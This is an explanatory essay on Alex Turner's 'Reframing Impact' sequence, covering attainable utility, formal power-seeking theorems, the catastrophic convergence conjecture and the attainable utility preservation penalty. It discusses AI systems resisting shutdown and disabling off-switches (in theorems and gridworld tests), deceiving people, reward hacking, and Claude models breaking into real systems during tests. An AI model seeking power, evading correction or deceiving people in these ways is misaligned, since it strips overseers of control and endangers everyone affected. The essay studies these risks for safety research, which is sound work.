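# Alex Turner's "Reframing Impact": what makes an event big, and how an AI's impact might be limited

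## What makes an event a big deal: value impact and objective impact

An impact measure is a rule that scores how much an AI's actions affect things, so that designers can penalize large effects. AI safety researchers want such a rule because nobody knows how to write down everything people care about. If a designer tells a machine only to make paperclips, a capable enough machine could ruin forests and cities while following the instruction literally. If the designer could also tell it to keep its impact low, it might make some paperclips and change little else. This second instruction is appealing because it might not require anyone to explain human values to the machine first.

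Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher who posts online as TurnTrout, took up the problem in *Reframing Impact* (2019), an illustrated sequence of 15 posts on the discussion sites LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. The first part is about why people think some things are big deals, the second about why capable, goal-directed AIs would by default have incentives to affect people catastrophically, and the third about how to build agents without those incentives. Turner spent about 700 hours on the sequence over nine months. It reworks ideas from his 2018 post "Towards a New Impact Measure", which proposed a penalty on changes in an AI's ability to achieve various goals. Turner came to think that post had failed to convey the change of viewpoint behind the penalty, and wrote the sequence to explain it properly.

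In the opening post, also titled *Reframing Impact*, Turner claims that an impact measure would be the first proposed safeguard that might stop a powerful agent with an imperfect objective "without assuming anything about the objective". Value learning, in which the machine infers human preferences, does not qualify because it depends on getting the values right, and the safeguard is needed when the designer has got them wrong. Turner thinks quantilizers, which pick at random from the better actions in some ordinary range instead of searching for the single best one, come closer. But someone has to supply a range that is safe to pick from, and a larger share of the plans available to an already powerful agent could be catastrophic. Turner also worries that corrigibility, the property of accepting correction, could fail because an agent's early actions might leave people unable to correct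 it.

The sequence takes its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards. A Markov decision process is a simple mathematical model of a world. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and for each state and action the probability of every state that might come next; nothing earlier matters. A reward function gives each state a number, and in the sequence it stands for a goal (Turner later rejected that way of thinking about reward). A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. Discounting makes later rewards count for less: with a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 0.35. An optimal policy for a reward function R collects the largest expected discounted total. Starting from state s, that total is

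V*(s) = max over policies of E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …], where s₀ = s.

Turner wrote the first part of the sequence for a general audience and included none of this, but the informal idea he reaches there is close to V*.

### Pebbles, torture and an asteroid

Turner begins by asking what people's minds must be computing when an event feels like a big deal to them. *Value Impact*, the first post after the introduction, presents three situations to two judges. One is the reader, and the other is XYZ, a robot from the planet Pebblia and a member of the Pebblehoarders, who morally value collections of pebbles.

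One day all the pebbles on Pebblia turn into obsidian blocks, which every Pebblehoarder knows are worthless. XYZ does not know that anyone can make more pebbles, so to XYZ the universe has lost everything that mattered. A human might worry about relations with a planet of distraught robots, but would not grieve over one kind of stone changing into another. Humans then learn that other humans are being tortured on a faraway planet, Iniron, and feel a pull to help. XYZ feels none, because no pebbles are at stake. Even standing on Iniron, XYZ would think only about how the news affected its own concerns.

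Turner next considers an asteroid hitting the Earth, and varies the judge's location as well as the judge. A human and a Pebblehoarder on Earth would both have every reason to mind, since the robot can't hoard pebbles if it is destroyed. A human on Pebblia would still mourn, but a Pebblehoarder there would not care.

Turner uses these cases to divide impact into two kinds. Value impact matters to agents with particular goals, as the obsidian does to Pebblehoarders and the torture does to humans. Objective impact matters to agents in general, almost whatever they want, as the asteroid does to anyone standing under it. Turner notes that objective impact still depends on an agent's place and time. Finding $100 is useful to nearly any agent in the finder's position, but it makes no difference to the rest of the universe.

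Most real events have both value impact and objective impact. In Turner's example, a promotion has value impact because the person cares about the new position. The raise that comes with it is objective impact, because money is useful for many purposes. The two kinds of impact add together. When a reader asked whether a badly paid job that does a lot of good trades one kind for the other, Turner replied that they are only a way of breaking down the total effect on one agent.

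### Attainable utility

Turner (2019), in *Deducing Impact*, adds two constraints and then gives readers fifteen minutes to find one everyday sentence that explains all the cases. The first is that impact depends on vantage point. A traffic jam matters to a late commuter but not to anyone else, and a supernova that destroys the Earth doesn't matter to an alien in another star system. The second is that impact depends on a comparison with what people expected. Learning that the sun will not explode would be a big deal to people who had grown up expecting it to, but it has zero impact on everyone else because they already expected the sun to survive.

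Some readers' guesses were wrong but useful. One reader proposed that a thing is a big deal to the extent that it is surprising, measured as a percentage change from what one expected. Another pointed out that percentages can rank losses in the wrong order. A fall in utility from 100 to 1 is a 99% loss, and a further fall from 1 to 0 is a 100% loss, yet any sensible agent would use far more resources to prevent the first.

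In Turner's words, the question people ask themselves is "How does this change my ability to get what I want?" Turner calls this ability attainable utility (AU), meaning how well an agent can expect to achieve a given goal from its current position. The sequence illustrates this with a maze that has a goal tile in the far corner. Suppose reaching the tile gives a single reward of 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Three steps from the tile, attainable utility is 0.9³, or about 0.73. If a wall blocks the path and the detour takes six steps, it drops to about 0.53. If the wall seals off the tile, it drops to zero, the largest possible loss.

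An agent's feelings about an event depend on what it believes its attainable utility to be, so a player who does not understand the rules of the maze will not be upset by the wall. This also answers a reader who asked what changed when people on Earth learned about the torture on Iniron, since it was already going on. Their estimate of how good a future they could get changed, and they felt that change when they heard the news.

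How big a deal an event feels also depends on people's beliefs about their own behavior. In later discussion, Turner said that people feel impacted when a new observation changes their "on-policy value estimate", the value they expect given what they will actually do. This can differ a good deal from the value of acting as well as possible. In one example from the discussion, a sad person will probably mope and watch Netflix (probability 0.90, utility 1), but may text an ex (0.06, utility −500) or get some work done (0.04, utility 10). The best available option is worth 10, but the person's expected utility is −28.7. If the phone breaks and the other two options keep their relative odds, the best option is still worth 10, but the expected utility rises to about 1.4. On Turner's account the broken phone is a big relief, which seems right. The theory of how people feel impacted therefore uses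 a slightly different quantity from the formal work in the later posts, which mostly assumes optimal behavior.

### The case against measuring change in the world

Earlier work had mostly treated impact as a change in the world itself. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) suggested describing the universe with a huge number of well-chosen variables and counting an action as low impact if it barely changes their values. Turner's first proposal was about changes in the identities of objects, with a broken vase as the stock example. This approach had practical problems. By 2018 Turner had noticed that an agent penalized for all effects on the world has a motive to stop other people from causing any, while an agent that can exempt other people's effects has a motive to get them to cause the effects it would be penalized for.

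Turner (2019), in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, raises the more basic objection that the size of a change in the world's state doesn't determine how much it matters. Jumbling up stars that nobody can ever reach would change the state of the universe immensely but matter to no one. Kaj Sotala, commenting on the post, gave the similar example of moving a pile of money from the moon to Alpha Centauri, which is low impact because the money was already out of reach. Conversely, losing one's keys, failing a crucial exam and swallowing a pill that makes murder seem fine are all serious events, even though none of them changes an object's identity the way breaking a vase does.

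A second argument is a dilemma. Suppose that feelings of impact depended directly on the details of the world's state. Those details look different under different ontologies (a person's ontology is their ideas about what the world consists of). When a person's ontology changes, their feelings of impact either change too or stay the same.

If feelings about what is a big deal depend on beliefs about what things consist of, then confusion about the latter should cause confusion about the former. Turner asks the reader to imagine not knowing what matter consists of and receiving a $20,000 bonus, and predicts that it would feel exactly as good as it would to someone who knows about atoms. If the feelings do not depend on such beliefs, they should hold steady through an ontological crisis, in which a person reads some physics, concludes that there are only particles, and wonders whether love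 can exist. But Turner went through such a crisis two years earlier and remembers being unsure what was a big deal. AU theory's explanation is that someone who no longer knows whether anything has value cannot tell whether there is any utility to attain.

The remaining argument is that preserving an object, or access to some state of the world, matters because of what it means to somebody. By contrast, Turner thinks there is no further explanation for why it matters to be able to get what one wants. If AU theory had come first, nobody would have thought to add a term for the state of the world. Turner grants that something must be physically different for an event to feel impactful, but adds that not every physical difference is impactful.

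The stars example is persuasive and needs very little introspection. The bonus example is weaker than it looks, because a person who forgets about atoms still knows about money, employers and rent, and so can still see a bonus as a large change. The example counts against scoring impact by the positions of particles, which hardly anyone wanted to do, but not against measures built on familiar objects. The ontological crisis example relies on one person's memory of one episode, and Sotala doubted the diagnosis. In Sotala's view, people fundamentally care about feeling safe, loved or competent, and most crises about physics don't affect those concerns.

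Ricardo Meneghin defended state-based measures. He argued that a useful agent's internal representation already gives weight to what matters for its purposes and ignores details such as the air it displaces, rather than storing the world as a list of atoms. If humans are important enough to the agent's plans that it might want to kill them, they will have a lot of weight in that representation, and distance within it would give "an useful impact measure for free". This answers the example of the stars, but it builds the AI's priorities into the measure of distance. How much a person matters to an AI that wants to get past them may have little to do with how much their death matters to anyone else. Turner had already considered a related idea, in which impact is the ability to reach various states weighted by how much people care about them, and called it "the AU theory with extra steps".

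The field has since moved somewhat toward Turner's view. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), a review of impact penalties, contrasts an older measure, relative reachability, with Turner's penalty and a related one. The two newer measures keep the same intuition but use value functions "instead of just counting states".

### Hard cases

Readers examined the split between value impact and objective impact more closely than Turner did. One pointed out that the cash in the promotion example would be useless on Pebblia if the locals traded only in pebbles. Turner agreed and said that resources matter because of how they affect future possibilities, which depends heavily on context. So objective impact always depends on the environment, though not on goals.

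Another reader had recently got into a doctoral program at Berkeley, which felt like a big deal mainly because it was a chance to learn about AI alignment and be near friends. The reader simplified the case to a non-transferable $100 gift voucher for GameStop, a video game shop. Such a voucher serves more goals than pebbles do and far fewer than cash. Asked whether the line between the two kinds of impact falls at half of all agents or a tenth, Turner declined to draw one, saying that any natural event affects either a very high or a very low percentage of agents. The voucher looks like a natural counterexample. It is only a slight problem for the basic account, since it still changes how well its owner can get what they want, but it does suggest that the two kinds of impact are the ends of a scale.

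An agent that thinks every outcome is equally good is never impacted by anything, even an asteroid strike. Turner sets such agents aside as contrived, because they would not do much and would almost never appear if goals were drawn at random in any reasonable way. This reply is fair, but it means that "objective" has to be read as "for most agents", given some distribution over goals.

One reader gave the example of a taxi driver whose passenger names an address. This changes everything the driver will do for the next half hour, but the driver doesn't prefer one address to another. The reader thought this was impact in a perfectly good sense of the word, but to Turner it "just feels like learning something". Turner said the same about a distant planet, forever beyond anyone's influence, whose joys and sufferings exactly cancel out and which then blows up. The reader who made up the planet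 disagreed and found its destruction a big deal. There is no obvious way to settle such a disagreement, since each side is reporting a feeling. Turner had checked the intuitions on about 20 people before publishing, and acknowledged that the conclusions might hold only for people with similar minds.

Another worry is that someone might use the account as an instruction for an AI. John Wentworth observed that people's goals refer to things in their own model of the world, and those things need not exist. Some people, for example, want ghosts to be happy. An AI told to preserve such a person's estimate of attainable utility could do so by deceiving them, and an AI told to preserve the actual attainable utility would have to work out what that means for a ghost that doesn't exist. Turner accepted this and added a worse case. If a person is about to drive off a cliff and would realize it if they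 kept thinking, the AI would distract them to keep their estimate from plunging. For this reason Turner treats AU theory as a description of human feelings, not as a target for machines. The same reply applies to a commenter's objection that an AI would need a detailed grasp of human values before it could compute its impact on anyone. The penalty that Turner eventually proposes is based on the AI's own abilities instead.

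In the closing post Turner gave 95% credence to the claim that AU theory describes how people feel impacted, the highest of the seven credences listed there. Yet when a reader had struggled to see the claim as anything but a tautology, Turner had replied, "Well, the claim is tautological, after all!" These statements can hardly both be right about the same claim. If "big deal" simply means a change in one's ability to get what one wants, then no example could count against the claim, and 95% is too low. If the claim is a hypothesis about how people in general feel, then the taxi passenger's address and the exploding planet are evidence, some of it unfavorable, and 95% is high for a claim supported by thought experiments and about 20 early readers. The rest of Turner's argument needs only the more modest claim that losing the ability to get what they want is the kind of impact people most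 need a powerful AI not to have on them, and none of the objections challenges that.

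## Why unaligned goals might lead to catastrophe: power-seeking and the convergence conjecture

Attainable utility (AU) describes how an event affects one agent with one goal. To argue that an unaligned AI would endanger nearly everyone, Turner has to consider many goals at once. He does this with the AU landscape, the attainable utilities of many different goals taken together.

Turner's example is a person considering settling in a place with gems in the hills, a river and some grassland. The settler wonders how plentiful trade goods are, how easy it is to get drinking water and how fertile the soil is. These questions are about how attainable different goals would be from there. Farming the land makes it easier to grow food, but if the farm pollutes the river, clean water becomes harder to get. In a later post, a rival seizes the settlement, fortifies it and hires guards. The gems and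 soil are still there, but the first settler can do almost nothing with them, while the rival can do almost anything, including give them back. An event can also make a goal harder for one agent and easier for another. For example, when the sea floods a forest, survival becomes harder for deer and easier for fish.

In a Markov decision process, the landscape is the collection of optimal values V* for every possible reward function. Turner proved that this collection holds the same information as the structure of the environment, so someone who knew all the optimal values could work out which states lead to which.

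### Power as average attainable utility

People often use "power" to mean the ability to achieve goals in general, and Turner adopts that as the definition. An agent's power in a state is how well it could do from there, averaged over many goals it might have had. Turner (2019), in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, expressed this in a formula equivalent to

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)],

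where E is an average over reward functions R from some chosen distribution. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward of the current state, because the agent is already there and can't do anything about it. The factor in front converts a discounted total into an average reward per step. Without it, the total would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

*Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* (Turner and Riggs, 2019) illustrates the idea with a small world. An agent can take some candy and stay with it forever, or wait. If it waits, it next chooses between chocolate and a hug, and stays with that choice forever. Every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely.

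At the candy, the agent has no choices left. If candy is worth r per step, V* − R is γr/(1 − γ), and the factor in front reduces this to r, which averages 1/2. At the waiting state, the same calculation gives the larger of two random numbers, which averages 2/3, so waiting leads to more power.

Whether waiting is also the best move depends on the discount factor, γ. When γ is close to 0, the agent cares only about the next state, and waiting is optimal for half of all reward functions. When γ is close to 1, nearly all the reward comes from the state where the agent ends up. Candy, chocolate and the hug are equally likely to be the best final state, and the agent can reach two of the three only by waiting. Waiting is therefore optimal for two thirds of reward functions, even though none of them rewards the agent for having a choice.

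Power-seeking in this sense describes one action relative to others, so an agent can seek power at one step and give it up at the next. The agent that waits gains power, then uses it up by choosing chocolate. Turner compares this to consumers, who gain money to spend it.

### What the theorems establish

Turner and Riggs generalized the example. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution and γ is close enough to 1. If two moves lead to separate sets of final states, the move toward the larger set gives more power and is more likely to be optimal. In one tic-tac-toe position, a single move keeps five final outcomes open, and every other move ends the game at once. That single move has a 50% chance of being optimal for a random goal, and each of the others has a 10% chance. In one grid, an agent can stay forever in any of 11 states, one of which represents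 shutdown. Shutdown is the best of these states for only one goal in 11.

The post originally made the stronger, unconditional claim that optimal policies tend to seek power. The AI safety researchers Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy pointed out that Turner had misinterpreted one of his theorems, and he soon withdrew the general claim in a follow-up post, *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*. His counterexample is a student who can go to college and then choose between two careers, or go to trade school for a third career, with the option of college afterwards. Trade school leaves all three careers open, while college leaves only two. But if each career is equally likely to be the best, there is a two-in-three chance that the student wants a career that requires college, which makes trade school a detour. Turner (2022) calculated the figures for a similar environment in his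 doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*. The more powerful state has a power of 3/4, compared with 2/3 for the other, yet going there is optimal for only a third of reward functions.

The early theorems also assumed that each state's reward is independent of the rest, which is rarely true of real tasks. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) dropped that assumption. It instead considered every permutation of a reward function, meaning every way of reshuffling its rewards among the states, and counted how many favor each move. If candy, chocolate and the hug are worth 1, 2 and 3 in some order, there are six possible orders, and a farsighted agent should wait in four of them. The theorems require a symmetry in the environment, in that the possibilities one move opens must include a copy of those the other opens. Where this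 holds, at least as many permutations favor the move with more options as favor the other, whatever the original reward function.

Turner and colleagues proved that when an agent maximizes its long-run average reward, most versions of its reward function lead it to avoid ending up in any one particular state it can never leave. Models of a task often represent shutdown as such a state, and in those models optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man with the usual maze and ghosts but arbitrary rewards in place of the score, optimal policies tend to keep Pac-Man alive.

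*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends these results beyond perfect optimizers. A decision-maker is retargetable if changing some parameter redirects it from one set of outcomes to another. The parameter may be a goal, but it need not be. One example in the paper is a procedure that takes a number from 1 to 6 and picks outcome A if the number is 1 and outcome B otherwise. Five of the six settings lead to B, although the procedure maximizes nothing. A procedure that always picks A is not retargetable, so the result does not apply to it. Roughly, if people can aim a system at many different outcomes, and most of those outcomes require the system to keep running, then most settings will produce a system that keeps running.

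These theorems do not show that power-seeking harms anyone. Turner and colleagues conjectured that farsighted optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but acknowledged that they did not yet formally understand when this happens. John Wentworth wrote in a review of the 2019 post that the theorems treat each state of the world as a single block and so cannot explain why particular things, such as money or energy, are useful, and Turner agreed.

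Another reader observed that someone could find the same mathematics reassuring. If optimal agents tend to keep their options open, perhaps they will avoid irreversible changes. Turner answered that an agent keeps its options open only until it uses them. That is true, but the reader was right that the alarming conclusion needs a further argument about what happens to everyone else.

### The catastrophic convergence conjecture

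The further argument is informal. Turner imagines two agents, Ogre and Giant, each of which gets reward for its own power. Most things Ogre might want to do take resources, and Giant will protect its own power by keeping Ogre from using them. They are rivals even though their reward functions are identical, because they can't both be in charge. Most agents do not want power for its own sake, but Turner thinks they usually end up competing for the same resources anyway.

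This leads Turner to the catastrophic convergence conjecture (CCC): "Unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies ..." Turner defines a catastrophe as an event that destroys an agent's ability to get what it wants. An objective catastrophe, such as an asteroid strike, does this to a great many agents.

Turner thinks the conjecture follows from two claims. The first is that humanity's long-term attainable utility remains reasonably high as long as people keep control over the future. The second is that, realistically, agents have an incentive to take control from people only to gain power for their own goals.

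Turner accepts the common view that human values are complicated and fragile, so that a future missing just one of them, such as the dislike of boredom, could be close to worthless. He thinks this is compatible with the claim about human control, because people's ability to build a good future is much sturdier than the value of any one future. An agent that values only universes where nobody has ever tied a shoe can lose everything in a moment. Humans have many sources of value, and a bad event in one place does not stop them from making things better in another. They can recover from most things as long as they have energy, time and competence.

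Turner qualifies nearly every part of the conjecture. "Tend to" allows for exceptions, such as a reward function whose only optimal policy is to do nothing, which is unaligned but harmless. An "evil" reward function that values hurting people leads to catastrophe, but not because of power-seeking. An AI that mismanages a power grid could also trigger a nuclear war without seeking power.

A reward function is aligned if all its Blackwell-optimal policies do what people want, and unaligned otherwise. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it stays optimal as the agent cares more and more about the future. This definition of alignment depends on how the AI's behavior affects people, not on the AI's intentions.

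The conjecture covers only "optimal policies", meaning the behavior that would score best, which may not be what training produces. Turner also means it to apply to the real world, or some other complex environment with many agents, so a perfect tic-tac-toe player is not a counterexample. He considers a single capable AI acting on the world and sets aside the risks that arise when many people deploy such systems.

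Even with these qualifications, the conjecture can be read in two ways. On the strong reading, most unaligned goals have catastrophic optimal policies, and power-seeking is the reason. On the weak reading, if a goal that is not evil has a catastrophic optimal policy, power-seeking is usually the reason, however common such goals are. Turner's explanations fit the weak reading better. The next step in the sequence, inferring that an AI that does not gain power will not cause a catastrophe, also depends on the weak reading. The strong reading is relevant to how worried people should be in the first place.

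One commenter noticed that the wording does not quite support that inference. People teleported to the moon tend to die for lack of oxygen, but it does not follow that they would survive if they had oxygen. Similarly, an AI that cannot cause a catastrophe by gaining power might still cause one some other way. The weak reading therefore has to include the claim that, without power-seeking, nothing else would commonly cause catastrophe.

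In the closing post, Turner gave the conjecture 70% credence. He gave 75% to a separate claim, closer to the strong reading, that agents trained by powerful reinforcement learning algorithms on arbitrary reward signals generally try to take over the world. In a footnote to the second figure, he conceded that the theorems cover only optimal policies in environments the agent can fully observe, and added that there were also strong intuitive arguments for power-seeking.

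### Do the theorems predict what real systems will do?

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks they do not. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) raised five challenges to such theorems. He later reworked that paper as *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), keeping two of the challenges and adding another.

Thorstad disputes the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. He thinks writers often slide into this claim from the much weaker one that power would help many agents achieve their goals. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Turner's sense of power is also broad: an agent gains power whenever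 it becomes better placed to achieve its goals, so an agent that wanted to save the whales would seek power too.

Thorstad also argues that the threat the theorems describe may be easy to remove. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most versions of a reward function favor going there. If real agents would behave this way, Dreamland is an easy fix. But if they would see that its states are all much the same, counting states is not a good guide to their behavior.

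Thorstad's new challenge is that an agent acts on its own values, so counting permutations of those values matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a possible set of values, but he does not think he came close to having them. Adding blackmail and murder to the options greatly increases the number of permutations that favor crime, without making him any more likely to be a criminal. He expects something similar of a superintelligent AI with a reasonable, if imperfect, capacity for moral learning.

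Turner and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They noted that some permutations may be more likely than others in practice, since designers try to specify good reward functions, but that the bad ones may be hard to avoid. The 2019 post makes a similar point with an analogy. Someone with good reason to believe that typing random strings usually blows up the computer and kills the user would not feel safe just because they planned to type a thesis. They would want to know what causes the explosions. Thorstad's answer is that results that assume nothing about the designers show at most that designers should use some judgment, and that whether good judgment is hard to exercise is a separate question.

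Thorstad is right that the theorems cannot settle that question, but his own optimism is not well supported. Part of his evidence is that when he asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer charged with curing cancer, it refused to give everyone tumors to speed up the research. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about how a capable agent would act over a long task. His arguments also count mainly against the strong reading of Turner's conjecture. Even if few AIs would ever seek catastrophic amounts of power, power-seeking could still be the usual reason when an optimal policy is catastrophic.

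### Catastrophe without a gain in power

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, challenged the weak reading. She pointed out that pandemics, accidental nuclear war and extreme climate change could all devastate the world without anyone taking it over. A superintelligent AI could set off such a disaster fairly easily, because the world is fragile. In her example, a general-purpose AI is asked to develop a novel virus in a synthetic biology laboratory. If it accidentally lets the virus escape, the pandemic could kill most or all life on Earth, even if this didn't help the AI design more viruses.

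Turner could treat this as one of the exceptions that "tend to" allows, like the mismanaged power grid. His conjecture is about what makes a catastrophic policy optimal, and an accident is usually a mistake. An AI that needed living people to keep the laboratory running would also have a reason to be careful. But if it did not need them and was rewarded only for new viruses, it would do best by skipping any safety precaution that did not protect its own work, since precautions take time. The escape would then be a foreseeable result of the optimal policy, caused by indifference.

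The case is a problem especially for Turner's second claim. That claim is about why an AI would take control from people, but people can also lose control of the future without anyone taking it. Turner acknowledged Krakovna's intuitions in a footnote to his 70% credence. How much the objection matters depends on how often a capable AI could do its task best by ignoring a deadly side effect, and nobody in the exchange estimated that.

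*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes a much milder case of harm from careless pursuit of a task. During security tests, Claude models broke into real systems after discounting evidence that the systems were real. Neither Anthropic nor Krakovna draws this comparison, and it is imperfect because breaking into a system also gives an agent new access.

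### Reward and goals

Turner himself made the broadest criticism of the theorems. In May 2023 he added a notice to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling the post beautiful, "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He now thought it gave a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do, and he urged readers to read his essay "Reward is not the optimization target" instead. The post on the conjecture now has a similar warning.

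The essay argues that a trained system does not, in general, try to get reward. During training, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. A robot rewarded for picking up trash may learn to recognize trash, look for it and put it away without ever representing reward or wanting more of it. If this is right, we can infer little about the share of trained systems that will seek power from the share of reward functions whose optimal policies do, because a trained system need not be pursuing the reward function that trained it. This criticism applies less to the 2022 theorems, because we can treat the reward function as a setting that people change and use the theorems to study what the training process then produces.

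Some commenters objected to the correction. One, who had made a similar point earlier, thought Turner had put it far too strongly and that fewer researchers had made the mistake than he supposed. Another insisted that large language models do optimize reward, and cited reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating. But reward hacking does not settle the matter, because training that rewards cheating could strengthen a habit of cheating even in a system that does not pursue reward.

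The conjecture can still hold after the correction, because it is about goals and their optimal policies. But it then applies to whatever goals a trained AI turns out to have, and designers cannot learn those goals from the reward function they wrote.

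## Attainable utility preservation: the penalty, its design choices and its tests

Turner conjectures that unaligned goals usually lead to catastrophe through power-seeking. If so, an agent with no incentive to change its power should have little incentive to cause a catastrophe. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is Turner's attempt to build such an agent. The agent earns reward for its task, minus a penalty for changing its ability to achieve other goals.

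Turner begins with an idealized version, in which the penalty tracks the agent's power in the everyday sense. If the task is to make paperclips, building lots of factories or copying itself would give the agent much more power, so the penalty should outweigh the reward from the extra paperclips. Doing nothing would earn no reward, so Turner expects the agent to settle on something like a narrow improvement in production efficiency. One reader asked whether an agent told to invent a better solar cell could read a materials science textbook, since knowledge brings power. The penalty is weighed against reward and doesn't forbid every gain in power, and Turner replied that the answer depends on how much power the reading gains compared with other plans.

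Because the penalty concerns only the agent's own abilities, it avoids some old problems with impact measures. Designers do not have to settle what the world consists of, or work out which distant events the agent is responsible for. Jumbling up unreachable stars, for example, incurs no penalty. But the penalty also holds back well-meaning agents. An AUP agent probably could not stop someone else's unaligned superintelligence, since that would take a lot of power.

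Turner gave 85% credence to the claim that idealized AUP prevents catastrophe if the convergence conjecture is true. He gave the conjecture itself 70%, which implies about 60% credence that both hold. He used "catastrophe" in a narrow sense. A reader imagined a health assistant whose objective counts a dead patient as one who never gets sick. Killing the patient would not make the assistant more powerful. Turner agreed that an AUP agent might still do bad things of this kind, but did not count them as catastrophes.

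### The penalty in practice

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced "power" with something a computer can calculate. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, which are reward functions that the agent does not pursue. For each one, the agent learns a value Q(s, a), which is how well it could do at that goal if it took action a in state s and then pursued the goal as well as possible. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the agent's reward is

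R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

where the sums run over the auxiliary goals. The division keeps the penalty's size roughly the same whatever units the auxiliary rewards come in. Lambda (λ) sets how heavily the penalty counts.

Suppose a crate stands between an agent and its destination. The agent can push the crate into a corner, where it will stay forever, or take a slightly longer route that leaves the crate movable. Suppose also that the only auxiliary goal has an attainable utility of 0.8 if the agent waits, 0.4 if it wedges the crate and 0.76 if it goes round. With λ at 1, the penalty is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for wedging the crate and 0.04/0.8 = 0.05 for going round. At the experiments' discount factor of 0.996, two extra steps would take less than 0.01 off a reward of 1, which is far less than the 0.45 difference between the penalties, so the agent does better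 by going round.

In these experiments the auxiliary goals were random. Each state's reward was a random number between 0 and 1, so the goals contained no information about crates or people. Turner and his coauthors argue that this can work because the abilities to achieve different goals are linked. A factory robot that breaks expensive equipment makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one its designers meant to give it. If the robot avoids such damage, the designers can correct a badly written reward function before it is too late.

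Using random goals also connects the penalty to power, which is the agent's average attainable utility over many goals. The average size of the changes in attainable utility is always at least as large as the size of the change in the average, so an action that greatly changes the agent's power gets a large penalty. An action can also get a penalty without changing power, by making some goals easier and others harder.

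### Five gridworlds and the choices they test

The formula does not specify what to compare an action with, whether gains in ability should count, or how far ahead to look. Turner and colleagues tested these choices in gridworlds, small game levels in which an agent moves from cell to cell or waits. The agent usually earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal cell. The experimenters also deducted 2 from its score if it caused a particular side effect, but the agent never observed this deduction.

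Two of the levels test for ordinary side effects. In Options, the shortest route wedges a crate in a corner, and in Damage, it runs into a pacing human. An agent without a penalty took the shortest route in both. Every version of AUP avoided both side effects.

In the Interference level, a pallet is moving toward a human, and the agent should leave the pallet alone. The level tests whether a penalty gives the agent a new reason to interfere. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalized for every change from that state, even the movement of a clock's hands. The agent with this baseline intervened to stop the pallet.

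In Offset, a vase on a conveyor belt is about to break, and the agent earns its reward by rescuing the vase. An inaction baseline compares the present with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. In that case the vase would have broken, so the agent keeps incurring a penalty while the vase is intact. The agent therefore rescued the vase, collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt.

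AUP uses a stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the agent incurs no further penalty. But if the agent is driving a car and does nothing, it may crash, so AUP penalizes it for every moment it steers. Turner answers that the designer should choose a more suitable default than literally doing nothing.

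The Correction environment tests whether the agent accepts being switched off. Unless the agent disables its off-switch within two steps, the episode ends before it can finish its task. Ideally, it leaves the switch alone and fails the task. Penalizing only decreases in ability doesn't help, because avoiding shutdown increases the agent's ability to achieve almost anything compared with doing nothing. AUP therefore penalizes both increases and decreases.

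Even that is not enough if the agent compares outcomes only one step ahead. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. With a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250, and waiting one step before disabling it is worth 249. The penalty before scaling is only 1, although the real choice is between staying on indefinitely and shutting down. A longer inaction rollout fixes this by comparing disabling the switch and then waiting several steps with waiting the whole time. An agent that waits the whole time has shut down by the end, so the difference is large. The rollout runs to the ninth time step in the paper, and covers five steps in the sequence's post on the experiments, *Attainable Utility Preservation*.

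The ablation study changed one design choice at a time, with these results:

| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with all the choices above | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, one-step comparison | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
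| AUP, decreases only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

The version that passed every level had a perfect model of its tiny world. The one-step version, which learned by trial and error, left the off-switch alone only when λ was above 1. With λ that high, it never reached a goal cell in any level. Reaching the goal ends the episode and reduces every auxiliary attainable utility to zero, so the scaled penalty is λ. The agent's net reward for finishing is therefore 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is above 1.

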